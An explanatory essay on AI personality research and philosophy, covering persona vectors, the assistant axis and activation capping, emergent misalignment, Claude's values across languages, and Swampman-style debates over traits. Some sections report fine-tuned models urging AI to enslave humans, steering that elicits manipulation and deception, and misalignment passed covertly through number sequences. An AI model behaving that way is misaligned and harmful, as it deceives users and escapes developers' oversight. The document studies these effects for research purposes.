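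In the textbook's example of a vector for "evil", a low setting made the model's advice slightly less ethical, a medium setting led it to suggest manipulation and deception, and a high setting produced extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. Chen and colleagues found similar gradations for sycophancy and making things up. The activations just before a reply begins also predict how strongly the reply will express a trait. Prompts and training data move the model along the same vectors, which is the best reason to think of a vector as a disposition in the network more than a convenient way to change its behavior.

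Feng and colleagues later extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait. The vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary" pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a similarity of −0.843 on a scale where −1 is exactly opposite. Vectors for different traits were almost unrelated. For nine of the ten vectors, personality scores changed almost in proportion to α. The researchers chose the five dimensions in advance, so the resemblance to the human Big Five can't show that a model's ordinary behaviour varies along them. They also measured the effect with personality scores, which persona prompts have changed much more than they have changed choices.

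### The assistant axis and drift in conversation

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 responses for each role. They then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main dimensions along which these averages varied, without choosing the dimensions in advance.

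The largest component was almost the same in all three models. It ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters to reviewers, analysts and consultants, and the default assistant was very close to the consultants' end. On the other components that Lu and colleagues checked, the assistant was somewhere in the middle. They define the assistant axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over all the roles.

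The same analysis with 240 traits gave a component with "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at one end and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other. This combines several human traits. When Lu and colleagues pushed base models along the axis and had them complete the words "I would describe myself as", both models mentioned agreeable traits more often. Gemma also mentioned extraverted and neurotic traits less often, and Llama mentioned openness less often. The resulting character is kind, calm and a little dull, which sounds more like the manner expected in certain jobs than like a human trait. Completions about purpose also increasingly described therapists and consultants. A shared role can make traits occur together, as the simulation of social niches showed for people.

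Lu and colleagues think the axis largely predates post-training, and the experiment with base models supports this view. They also found nearly identical components in Gemma's base model, but this is weaker evidence because the base model was reading responses that the post-trained model had written. The match shows only that both models distinguish the same characters when reading.

To see whether models stay near the assistant end, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to that end during coding and writing tasks, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier study that found similar movement in Llama 2 70B, which drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

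Distance from the assistant end moderately predicts bad behaviour. After a model had played a role, the distance correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often the model gave harmful answers. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the model gave more harmful answers after playing the demon.

Lu and colleagues could also keep a model near its default with a method called activation capping:

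$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here v is the assistant axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of the activation h along it, and τ is the lowest permitted position. If τ is 5, the formula adds 3 units of v to an activation at position 2 and leaves any activation at 5 or above unchanged. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that set up a bad persona, with no loss on tests of ability.

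It is less clear whether drift is a change of character. The textbook describes it as building up turn by turn, but Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message alone explained 53–77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis. They conclude that a model's position depends mainly on that message and less on its previous position. If so, drift is more like a shy person being talkative for an evening than a lasting change. The analysis can't fully separate the effect of the latest message from that of the model's previous position, because messages in one conversation resemble each other. A better test would be to switch to a coding question after a long emotional conversation. A model that had only reacted to the user should return to its default at once.

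### What changes when a model learns to write bad code

If a system's behaviours depend on one another, training it to misbehave in one way should affect its other behaviours. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) analyse a case they came across unexpectedly in 2025. After they trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, it made disturbing statements in conversations unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. They call this emergent misalignment.

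According to Nature Asia, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to selected unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the 20% figure comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% is the better guide to how often the misalignment extends to unrelated questions. Writing insecure code and giving misaligned answers are clearly linked, but loosely, since most of the model's answers to unrelated questions stayed acceptable.

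Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code, presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The persona selection model predicts this result, because writing flawed code for a lesson isn't evidence of malice.

The effect appears across different models and kinds of training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it with several artificial datasets, with reinforcement learning, and in models without safety training. They also found that one internal feature, which they call the toxic persona, controlled the misalignment most strongly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that four unrelated domains share a small set of directions that exist before the harmful training. Blocking these directions during training prevented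 the broad misalignment, and adding them to an untouched model produced it.

Changing one of these features alters many behaviours that seem to have little in common, so such features could link behaviours in a network much as hormones and brain circuits may in people.

The pattern of changes is less human. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after harmful training. Features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm grew stronger. Strengthening single features in well-behaved models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

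Deception and manipulation plausibly go together in real people too. But sarcastic people aren't known for wanting to enslave humanity, and few programmers who write insecure code want to. Those combinations are typical of fictional villains. The model's dispositions seem to follow how writers combine traits, which only partly matches how traits combine in people.

Training can evidently also pass on dispositions by a route that has little to do with what the text means. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in 2026, describes a GPT-4.1 model that researchers had made misaligned by training it on insecure code. They had it generate sequences of numbers, removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned as well. This result doesn't fit the idea that the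 network infers a character from the text, because a reader would learn nothing about the writer's character from such numbers.

Emergent misalignment is easy to undo. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues restored a model's alignment by training it on a few hundred harmless examples. A disposition can therefore affect many behaviours without being very durable.

### Claude in 20 languages

Experiments of this kind deliberately disturb a system, whereas Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) covers ordinary use. The company sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had asked for something subjective, such as advice. The sample was split equally between three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages. For each conversation, Claude itself recorded which of 339 values, such as accuracy or encouragement, appeared in the replies. After adjusting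 for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, the researchers looked for values that tended to occur together.

They found four main axes: deference against caution, warmth against rigour, depth against brevity, and candour about uncertainty against confident execution. Together these capture 15% of the variation, and The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out that this means 15% of what remained after the adjustments. If the 339 values had been unrelated, four axes would have captured only about 1%. The values do cluster, then, but most of the variation is outside the clusters. (Errors in the labels would also make the clusters look weaker than they are.)

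The axes don't match the Big Five. Warmth and rigour, for instance, are opposite ends of one axis, but they resemble agreeableness and conscientiousness, which aren't opposites in people. However, these axes mainly describe how Claude's replies vary between conversations. A doctor may also be warmer in one consultation and more exact in another, even if warm doctors are no less exact than others on average.

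Anthropic calls the differences between its models small but detectable. On the first axis, Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were 0.14 and 0.09 towards deference. The mean of their squares is 0.028, so the choice of model accounts for about 3% of the variance on that axis, much as in Zierahn and colleagues' questionnaire scores. Here too, we can learn almost nothing about the model from a single conversation, but the mean of 100 conversations would have a reliability of about 0.74. Like a person, each model has a steady average but varies widely around it from one conversation to the next.

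However, the average is specific to each version. On this axis, Opus 4.6 was 0.33 standard deviations from its successor, Opus 4.7, but only 0.05 from Sonnet 4.6, a different product of the same generation.

Claude's behavior also varied with language. It was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, most rigorous in English and Russian, most cautious in English, and most deferential in Arabic. Anthropic notes that two people asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could come away with different impressions of the plan's quality.

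It is unclear why Claude's character appears to change between languages. The amount and kind of training data differ, as do conventions of politeness, and either could contribute. The way warmth was measured could also contribute. Polite language was one of the signs of warmth, and a polite phrase that is routine in Hindi might sound unusually warm if translated into Russian. If Claude's labels don't mean the same thing in every language, some of the apparent change may be a failure of measurement invariance.

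### Memory and life events

Developers train a model before anyone uses it, but an agent that keeps a memory could continue to change through experience, much as people's characters do. In a simulation that Ryosuke Takata and colleagues published in *Entropy* in 2024, identical agents with separate memories became different from one another as they interacted. A small early difference, such as whom an agent meets first, can change what it remembers and therefore what it does next. Cloned fish and inbred mice also developed individual differences, but their experiences changed their bodies and brains. If agents share one fixed network, they differ only in the text they receive, so swapping two agents' memories would also swap their characters.

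Diverging is also easier than developing as people do. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 personas and 11 life events, including a first job, marriage, divorce and retirement. A model answered a 44-item Big Five questionnaire as one of the personas, was given a life event, wrote a reflection on it and answered the questionnaire again. The main comparison covered 11 models.

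The personas changed, but often not as people do. Research on people gives an expected direction of change for 27 combinations of event and trait, and the models typically matched it in 14. The personas also changed about as often on traits for which the research gives no clear expected change. Retirement was the clearest failure. People tend to become less conscientious after retiring, but on a typical model 64% of personas became more conscientious and 7% became less.

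In Wang and colleagues' results, more personas rose in conscientiousness than fell after each of the 11 events, including unemployment and chronic illness, and more fell in openness than rose. Several traits changed together, but in much the same way whatever the event. This looks partly like a move towards the assistant character.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that the changes were rarely the right size, because only 11–16% fell within the human range of 0.035 to 0.14 points. This criticism is unfair to the models because the range describes average changes across many people, and individuals vary much more. Suppose people's trait scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 and correlate at 0.8 between two occasions. Their changes would then have a standard deviation of 0.7 × √(2 × 0.2), or 0.44, and only about 9% of people would fall within the range. The questionnaire is also too coarse,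 since a persona could land in the range only if its answers to a trait's items shifted by a net total of exactly one point.

The finding that personas change too uniformly is more convincing. For a typical event and trait, the standard deviation of the change across personas was 0.19. Wang and colleagues compare this with a human range of 0.5 to 0.8, but that range seems to describe variation in people's trait levels, not in how those levels change. Still, even the rough figure of 0.44 is more than twice the models' 0.19. A real divorce leaves some people calmer and others more anxious, depending on the marriage, whereas the personas were given much the same divorce and few other details to react to.

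The changes in self-description also barely affected decisions. In a further test of eight models, the correlation between these changes and changes in the personas' choices in everyday scenarios ranged from 0.003 to 0.105. After three unrelated turns of conversation, 63–85% of the clear changes in self-description still had the same direction. However, the event was still in the conversation, so this shows that the model continued to take it into account, but is only weak evidence of whether the changes would last once that text was gone.

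If a model's weights are fixed, a persona, a drift towards intimacy in a long conversation and the effects of an imagined divorce all disappear when the text that produced them is no longer in the model's input. The default assistant character would remain, along with the differences between model versions and any misalignment that training had caused, because these are in the weights. An agent's own experiences could have equally lasting effects if developers trained each copy on records of its past. Emergent misalignment suggests that these effects might spread well beyond the situations in the records. For example, an agent that had learned to cut corners in one job might become less honest in others.

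## Whether the origin of a pattern decides if it is personality

Suppose a future chatbot passes every behavioural test for personality as a result of its training. Its average behaviour stays stable from month to month, a few of its habits predict the others, and the same habits go together as in people. On a dispositional account, the chatbot has a personality, because a trait consists of present tendencies to behave, however they arose. On an etiological account, it may have only something that looks like a personality, because what a state or function is depends on the history that produced it.

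### The dispositional argument

The argument that history isn't required has four steps:

1. A trait is a lasting tendency to behave, think or feel in certain ways.
2. What a system tends to do in a given situation depends on its present organisation.
3. The past therefore affects a system's tendencies only through the traces it has left in that organisation. Two systems with the same organisation have the same tendencies, whatever their pasts.
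4. So a system can have a trait without any particular history, evolutionary or otherwise.

The second step is hard to deny. A glass shatters easily because of the bonds between its molecules, whether a craftsman or a machine made it. Most of the dispute is about the first step.

Personality psychologists have often defined traits this way, and Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, turned the definition into a method. For them, "Mary is arrogant" means that Mary has performed many arrogant acts over some period, compared with a norm. To find out which acts count toward a trait, they had students list acts by people they knew, and panels of judges rated how good an example of the trait each act was. For dominance, forbidding someone to leave the room was among the best examples and walking ahead of everybody else was among the worst. An observer can then count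 two people's dominant acts for a week and expect the person with the higher count to keep performing more of them. *Culture and the Behavioral Manifestations of Traits* used this approach in two cultures and found that in both, groups of acts formed a structure resembling the Big Five.

The count doesn't depend on why anyone acts, so the method would work for chatbots too. But it supports the argument less well than it seems to, because Buss and Craik treat a trait as a summary of acts up to the present. By that definition, a model that finished training a minute ago would have no traits because it has performed no acts. Yet according to the argument's third step, it already has the same tendencies as an exact copy with a year's record. The argument therefore requires a definition of traits that includes the acts a system would perform, as well as those it has performed.

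### Dennett's test for a real pattern

We learn something from counting acts only if the category is sensible. An observer could count everything Mary does on the left side of the street and learn nothing about her character. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) proposes a test for whether a pattern is real. The paper is about beliefs, but the test applies equally well to traits.

A picture might have 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, with each row alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers. Dennett calls this list the bit map. Describing the stripes once is much shorter, though if noise has given some dots the wrong colour, the description must also include those exceptions. On Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description.

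With the most efficient code, the exceptions take about 900 × H(p) bits, where p is the share of dots with the wrong colour and

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

If 1% of the dots are wrong, describing the exceptions takes about 73 bits. If 25% are wrong, it takes about 730, which is still fewer than the 900 needed to describe every dot individually. At 50%, it takes all 900, and the stripes are gone. A pattern can therefore be very noisy and still be real, which matters for personality psychology because the patterns it studies are noisy.

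Factor analysis finds shorter descriptions of data. A table of 100 people and 40 behaviours contains 4,000 scores. If two factors explain most of the variance, 280 numbers (two factor scores for each person and two loadings for each behaviour) reproduce most of the table. A dense pattern shortens the list of behaviours in this way, and a stable one means that each person doesn't need a new description every day.

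Two observers can find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot, one using a simple pattern with many errors and the other a complicated pattern with few. Both can get rich, and there may be no fact about which pattern is right. The Big Five and the assistant axis could likewise both be real patterns in one model's behaviour. But to be real, a pattern has to improve someone's predictions, and Big Five scores from models' self-reports have mostly failed to do that.

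One worry is that a clever observer can read almost any pattern into almost anything. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter criterion, which requires that a short computer program be able to translate the system's states into the pattern. If researchers needed hundreds of special rules to interpret a chatbot's behaviour as extraversion, the extraversion would come mostly from the rules rather than from the chatbot.

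Origin plays little part in either test. One of Dennett's pictures came from the same program as the striped ones, but with too much noise for anyone to see stripes. Dennett declines to say that the stripes are still there. If the right origin isn't enough to make a pattern real, it is hard to see why the wrong origin should rule one out.

### Functions that depend on the past

Philosophers developed etiological theories to explain biological functions, where history has a clearer role. The heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only pumping is its function, because hearts exist because they pump blood. In Larry Wright's version, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z.

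This formula is too loose, as Wright later conceded. Suppose a man grips a pole and the current running through him stops him from letting go. He is still gripping the pole because his grip conducts electricity, so by the formula, conducting electricity would be the function of his grip. Karen Neander's narrower definition is, roughly, that the function of a body part is whatever parts of that type did for an organism's ancestors that caused natural selection to favour the genes for those parts. By this definition, a pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, so we can say the gland is malfunctioning. A purely dispositional account has trouble with such cases, because the gland has no tendency to secrete melatonin.

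Functions matter to personality mainly through mental content, which is what a thought or desire is about. On a teleological theory of content, a state is about danger partly because of the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Neurotic people fear danger, so on this theory a system without any such functions couldn't be neurotic in the full sense. But Wright and Neander defined functions, and neither definition mentions personality traits. To rule out personality in a chatbot, defenders of the etiological view also have to show that personality traits are functions or consist of states that require them.

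### Whether Swampman is extraverted

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a being with all of his tendencies but none of his history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by chance, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. This Swampman seems to recognise Davidson's friends and moves into his house. Davidson denied that the replica could recognise anyone or have any thoughts, since it had never met these people or learned a word. Millikan, in *On Swampkinds*, distinguishes this missing personal history from the missing evolutionary history, which she thinks also matters.

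Suppose Davidson was extraverted. At a party that evening, Swampman would approach strangers exactly as Davidson would have. On the dispositional account, he is as extraverted as Davidson from the moment he comes into existence. Millikan doesn't discuss extraversion, but two of her arguments are relevant to it.

She points out that words such as "tall", "strong" and "quick" compare someone with his biological group, and Swampman has no such group. "Extraverted" is also a comparison, as Buss and Craik's norm makes explicit. But we can compare Swampman with the people around him instead. He is the same height as Davidson, so he is tall by their standards, and he is more talkative than most of the other guests. We can't call him tall for his kind, or say that his anxiety is a disorder, since that implies a way in which his brain is supposed to work.

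The other argument concerns what she calls real kinds, groups whose members resemble one another for a reason, so that we can learn about the rest by studying some of them. Davidson and other people form a real kind because of common descent and the pressures that keep a species stable. Davidson and Swampman form a different one because their insides are identical. Swampman and other people don't form one, so the science of human psychology doesn't cover him.

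For individual character, though, this distinction supports the case that Swampman has a personality. Millikan notes that we could learn from Swampman that Davidson speaks French with an accent and can be persuaded to play the piano, which we couldn't learn by examining other humans. Swampman's behaviour at the party would likewise reveal Davidson's extraversion, which sets him apart from much of his species.

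Denying Swampman biological functions therefore doesn't settle whether he is extraverted. He behaves like an extravert, but extraverts also want company and think about their friends. If Davidson and Millikan are right, Swampman has no thoughts at all, so he would have only the behavioural part of the trait. That conclusion depends on their theories of mental content, and someone who rejects those theories needs another reason to deny that he is extraverted. Davidson's objection would weaken over the years as Swampman got to know the friends himself, but Millikan's would not, because Swampman's brain would still have no evolutionary past.

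Read and Allesøe (2019), in *Why ‘Swampman’ would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson*, argue that the Swampman story fails on its own terms because it gives too little weight to the fact that Swampman appears suddenly and in a different place from Davidson.

Unlike Swampman, who has a human organisation but no history, language models have a long history of training and are organised very differently from humans. The third step of the dispositional argument compares systems with the same organisation, so it can't show that any chatbot shares a trait with a person. It removes one objection, but researchers still have to show that a chatbot's tendencies are like a person's.

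### If traits are causes

Buss and Craik's summaries don't explain behaviour, which many people expect a trait to do. On their view, a woman's dominance doesn't explain why she took charge after an accident, because calling her dominant only means that she often does such things. The explanation has to come from elsewhere, such as her genes or her social role. They contrast this with the view of David Armstrong and Robert Cummins, who identify a disposition with whatever causes the behaviour, so that brittleness is a kind of bond between molecules.

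If traits are causes, two systems can behave alike without sharing a trait. Buss and Craik themselves describe person A, who performs many more dominant acts than person B. A has little need to dominate but often does so for fear of failing in a role that demands it. B has a strong need to dominate but holds back because of a stronger fear of rejection. A is more dominant if we count acts, but B is more dominant if we compare motives. A chatbot that is friendly because raters rewarded friendly replies may differ in a similar way from a woman who is friendly because she enjoys company.

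This is a serious objection to judging personality by behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that a trait depends on its history. Even if traits are causes, the mechanism behind a trait is part of how a system works now, however it arose. A machine would therefore share the friendly woman's trait if training happened to give it the same mechanism.

Whether a machine can share a human trait then depends largely on how similar the mechanisms have to be. If they must match in every detail, no two people can both be extraverted, because no two brains have the same wiring. If both systems only need to respond strongly to rewards, as in DeYoung's cybernetic theory, a machine could be extraverted too. Persona vectors and the features behind emergent misalignment are internal causes with broad effects, but nobody has shown that they correspond to the causes behind human traits.

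### Two senses of "the same trait"

Biologists distinguish between homology, which is similarity due to shared ancestry, and analogy, which is similarity of function. A human arm and a penguin's flipper are homologous because both come from the forelimb of a common ancestor, although people throw with one and penguins swim with the other. A bird's wing and a fly's wing are analogous because both are used for flying but evolved separately. An emu's wings still count as wings because of their ancestry, although emus can't fly.

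If human and chimpanzee sociability come from a common ancestor, they are homologous, meaning that they are the same trait by descent. A chatbot's sociability can't be homologous with ours, because no ancestor passed the underlying mechanism on to both, but it could be analogous, meaning that it functions in a similar way. Someone who says that an AI can't have a human trait may mean by descent, and someone who says that it can may mean only in function, in which case they don't disagree.

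Millikan recalls an argument of this kind from William James. James's camping party had walked around a tree to see a squirrel, which kept moving so that it always faced them from the other side of the trunk. They argued about whether they had gone around the squirrel. They had if "going around" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it.

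The origin of a personality pattern matters because homologous and analogous traits justify different predictions. Homologous traits probably share parts, so a drug that calms anxious people is worth trying on anxious chimpanzees. Analogous traits need to share only what their function requires. The wings of birds and flies must both produce lift, but we can't learn how a fly's wing is built by studying feathers. If an AI agent had an analogue of conscientiousness, we could expect it to stick to long tasks despite distractions, but not to show any link between conscientiousness and other traits that depends on human hormones.

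### Training as a history of selection

An etiological account requires a history, but the history needn't be evolutionary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan allows functions to come from the selection of memes (ideas and practices that spread by copying). David Papineau appeals to learning, and Fred Dretske to conditioning, in which an inner state comes to control behaviour because of rewards.

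Training a network seems to provide a history of this sort. Post-training strengthens whatever features of the network led to highly rated replies. A feature that remains after training because it made replies more polite comes close to meeting Wright's second condition. Such a feature could also malfunction, for instance by making the model apologise in the middle of a recipe.

Whether training counts as selection depends on how strictly we use the word. In natural selection, variants compete and the more successful ones leave more copies. Pre-training instead calculates which small change to each of the network's numbers would improve its predictions, then makes that change, so no variants compete. Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection, because the model tries out replies and the procedure makes the better-rated ones more likely. The philosopher Justin Garson has argued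 for a looser notion of selection that requires only that some items last while others don't, even if nothing copies itself. Training probably meets that standard.

The developers' intentions also complicate the question. Teleological theories try to explain how one thing can be about another, so they can't start from functions that depend on what somebody wanted. A trackpad's function is to move the cursor only because designers or users intend it to. Developers who reward politeness also want something, but so does an owner who rewards a dog for sitting, and the dog's learned expectation of a biscuit is still the dog's own.

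If training can create functions, the etiological account no longer rules out personality in AI. It suggests that trained traits have different functions from evolved ones. Human sociability may exist because it brought our ancestors mates and allies, while a chatbot's may exist because raters liked it. The two could be different traits even if the behaviour looked identical in every test so far. The difference might show when a user needs to hear something unpleasant that a friend would say but a system trained for approval might not.

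### Evolution at second hand

A language model has no evolved ancestors, but it may still have an evolutionary history indirectly, because people wrote most of the text it learns from. When a model learns how frightened or jealous characters behave, it is learning about tendencies that evolution may have shaped. If humans had evolved to live alone, their novels would be different, and so would any model trained on them.

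The network gets its pattern from humans without inheriting the human mechanism, much as a plaster cast gets its shape from a face without sharing any of the tissue. The relation is therefore neither homology, which requires inheritance, nor analogy, which requires the pattern to have arisen independently.

Researchers could test how much of the pattern comes from the training text by changing that text. They would train many small models from scratch, each on one of three sets of artificial stories. In the first set, talkative characters tend to be cheerful, as talkative people do. In the second they tend to be gloomy, and in the third, talkativeness and cheerfulness are unrelated. All the models would then get the same assistant training, which would reward neither trait. Finally, the researchers would train one copy of each model to talk more, leave another copy unchanged, and compare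 how cheerful the two were in new tasks.

| Talkative characters in the stories | Effect of training to talk more, if the link comes from text | Effect, if the link comes from the demands of training |
|---|---|---|
| Tend to be cheerful | More cheerful | More cheerful |
| Tend to be gloomy | Less cheerful | More cheerful |
| Are no more cheerful than others | No change | More cheerful |

If both sources contribute, the gloomy stories might weaken the link without reversing it. The test works only for traits with different meanings, because stories in which shy people are loud would mostly change what "shy" means. The researchers also shouldn't generate the stories with an ordinary language model, because it might carry the usual associations into the text, perhaps in ways no reader would notice. This happened when a misaligned model passed on its misalignment through sequences of numbers.

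A companion experiment would use no human text. Agents would learn by reward in simulated worlds that contain opportunities, threats and distractions, and different agents would train in different worlds. If the agents then differed along human-like dimensions, that would show the pattern can arise without any data from evolved people. Designers would need to choose the worlds carefully, since they could easily build the expected traits into them.

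Neither experiment would separate the effects of evolution from those of culture, because text reflects both. Smaldino and colleagues' simulation allows for the possibility that talkative people are cheerful mainly because of the social roles available to them. If so, a model that learned this link from text would have acquired a cultural pattern.

### Who has the traits in a conversation

Even if history doesn't matter, a personality has to belong to something. In 2025 the philosopher Jonathan Birch argued that the lasting companion people seem to meet in a chat is an illusion. Each step in the conversation is a separate processing event, and data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might handle three successive steps. Many models also route different inputs through different parts of the network. In his view, only the written record continues through the conversation. A doctor who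 takes over a colleague's patient also receives a record, but reading the clinical notes doesn't make the two doctors the same person.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that two running copies of one model differ from two doctors. A second doctor who had all the first doctor's memories and dispositions would plausibly continue the first one's mental life. Keeling and Street concede that this reply doesn't cover services that switch between different models in one conversation.

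Their main reply to Birch is that the character emerges in the conversation, as the user and the model each form a picture of the other, and not inside the network, where Birch looks for it. They then apply Dennett's standard, by which the character has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is the best way to predict the conversation.

The example of Roberta and Callum is meant to show that this standard isn't too generous. In a game of *Dungeons and Dragons*, Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen and Callum plays a bard called Cadenza. Callum can predict what happens next from the Queen's wish for order at court. He can predict it equally well by thinking of Roberta, who wants to keep the game going and knows what the Queen is like. The second method also works when Roberta drops out of character, so the players' minds explain everything and there is no need to suppose that the characters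 have minds too.

In a chat, however, Keeling and Street find no suitable mind behind the character. The network may run in many copies, and outside conversations it behaves much like a base model, without a coherent psychology. But the character is not only in the user's imagination, because two users who predict that a chatbot will refuse a request can both find out whether they were right. This makes it different from Wilson, the volleyball that the stranded Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two would have no reason to agree about what Wilson would do next.

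Keeling and Street call their argument conditional because they don't try to prove that predictive value is all there is to having a mind. They also accept that a character told only "You are a pirate" may be too thin to need beliefs and desires. They don't resolve whether the network is as empty as they suppose. In the coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues, Claude's preferences affected text written in the user's voice, which is at least some evidence of an actor behind the character. Also, if a general description of helpful assistants predicts a chatbot's behavior as well as a description of its particular character does, the pattern is real but belongs to assistants in general. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* also disputes Birch's claim.

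The dispute matters less for personality than for friendship. Copies of the same weights running in Vancouver and Texas have the same tendencies, so the traits persist even if no companion does. Keeling and Street mention the Dread Pirate Roberts of *The Princess Bride*, a feared character whom several men play in turn.

They regard characters that exist only in the weights as merely potential, so on their view each conversation creates a new character. This makes measurement awkward, because Anthropic's sample of Claude's conversations would then be closer to a population of hundreds of thousands of short-lived individuals than to three systems observed many times. Differences between conversations would be differences between individuals, and any lasting character would belong to the model that produces all the conversations. Researchers who want to know whether one system has a stable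 character should therefore specify that by "system" they mean the model.

None of these positions settles whether anything is conscious, meaning whether it has experiences. Keeling and Street say that their argument doesn't show characters to be conscious. Birch rejects the idea of a lasting companion but thinks it worth investigating whether flickers of consciousness occur during single steps of computation. The dispute over history doesn't settle the question either. On a dispositional account that requires only behaviour, a chatbot that stays even-tempered when insulted can count as low in neuroticism whether or not it feels calm. Someone who denies it the trait because of its history hasn't shown that it feels nothing, unless they also hold that experience depends on the same history.

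### History as evidence

The dispositional argument is about what a trait is, so it doesn't show that we can ignore a system's past when working out which traits it has. Nobody can read a network's tendencies directly from its billions of numbers, so researchers have to infer them from a limited sample of behaviour. Knowing the system's history can help them choose between explanations that fit the sample equally well.

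Suppose that two chatbots have both been polite in every test. Suppose also that a generally polite chatbot will be polite in 95% of unfamiliar situations, while one that is reliably polite only in situations like the tests will be polite in 40%. The first chatbot's developers rewarded politeness in many kinds of conversation, so we give a probability of 0.9 that it is generally polite. The second chatbot's developers used only prompts that resemble the tests, so we give a probability of 0.5 that it is. The expected rate of politeness in unfamiliar situations is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 90%, for the first chatbot, and about 68% for the second. The forecasts differ because of what we know about how each chatbot was trained.

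Emergent misalignment is a real example. Two of Betley and colleagues' models learned to write the same flawed code, but only one was broadly misaligned. You couldn't tell which one from that shared behavior alone. The purpose given for the code in training was a better predictor.

History is useful here because it helps us guess at the present organisation. If we knew that organisation completely, the past would add nothing to our forecasts. The Swampman story makes history look unimportant partly because we know from the start that he is an exact replica, which we never know in ordinary life.

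A shared history also helps us generalise from one person to another. If a new colleague is talkative, we can expect her to be more cheerful than average, because the two traits go together in the human population and the reasons probably apply to her too. A talkative chatbot doesn't belong to that population and isn't a replica of anyone. We can expect it to be cheerful only if its training reproduced the link between the traits, and the villain-like combinations of traits in misaligned models show that training can also reproduce links from fiction. Human correlations are therefore a reasonable source of guesses about a chatbot, but we need to check those guesses against its behaviour in situations its training didn't cover.
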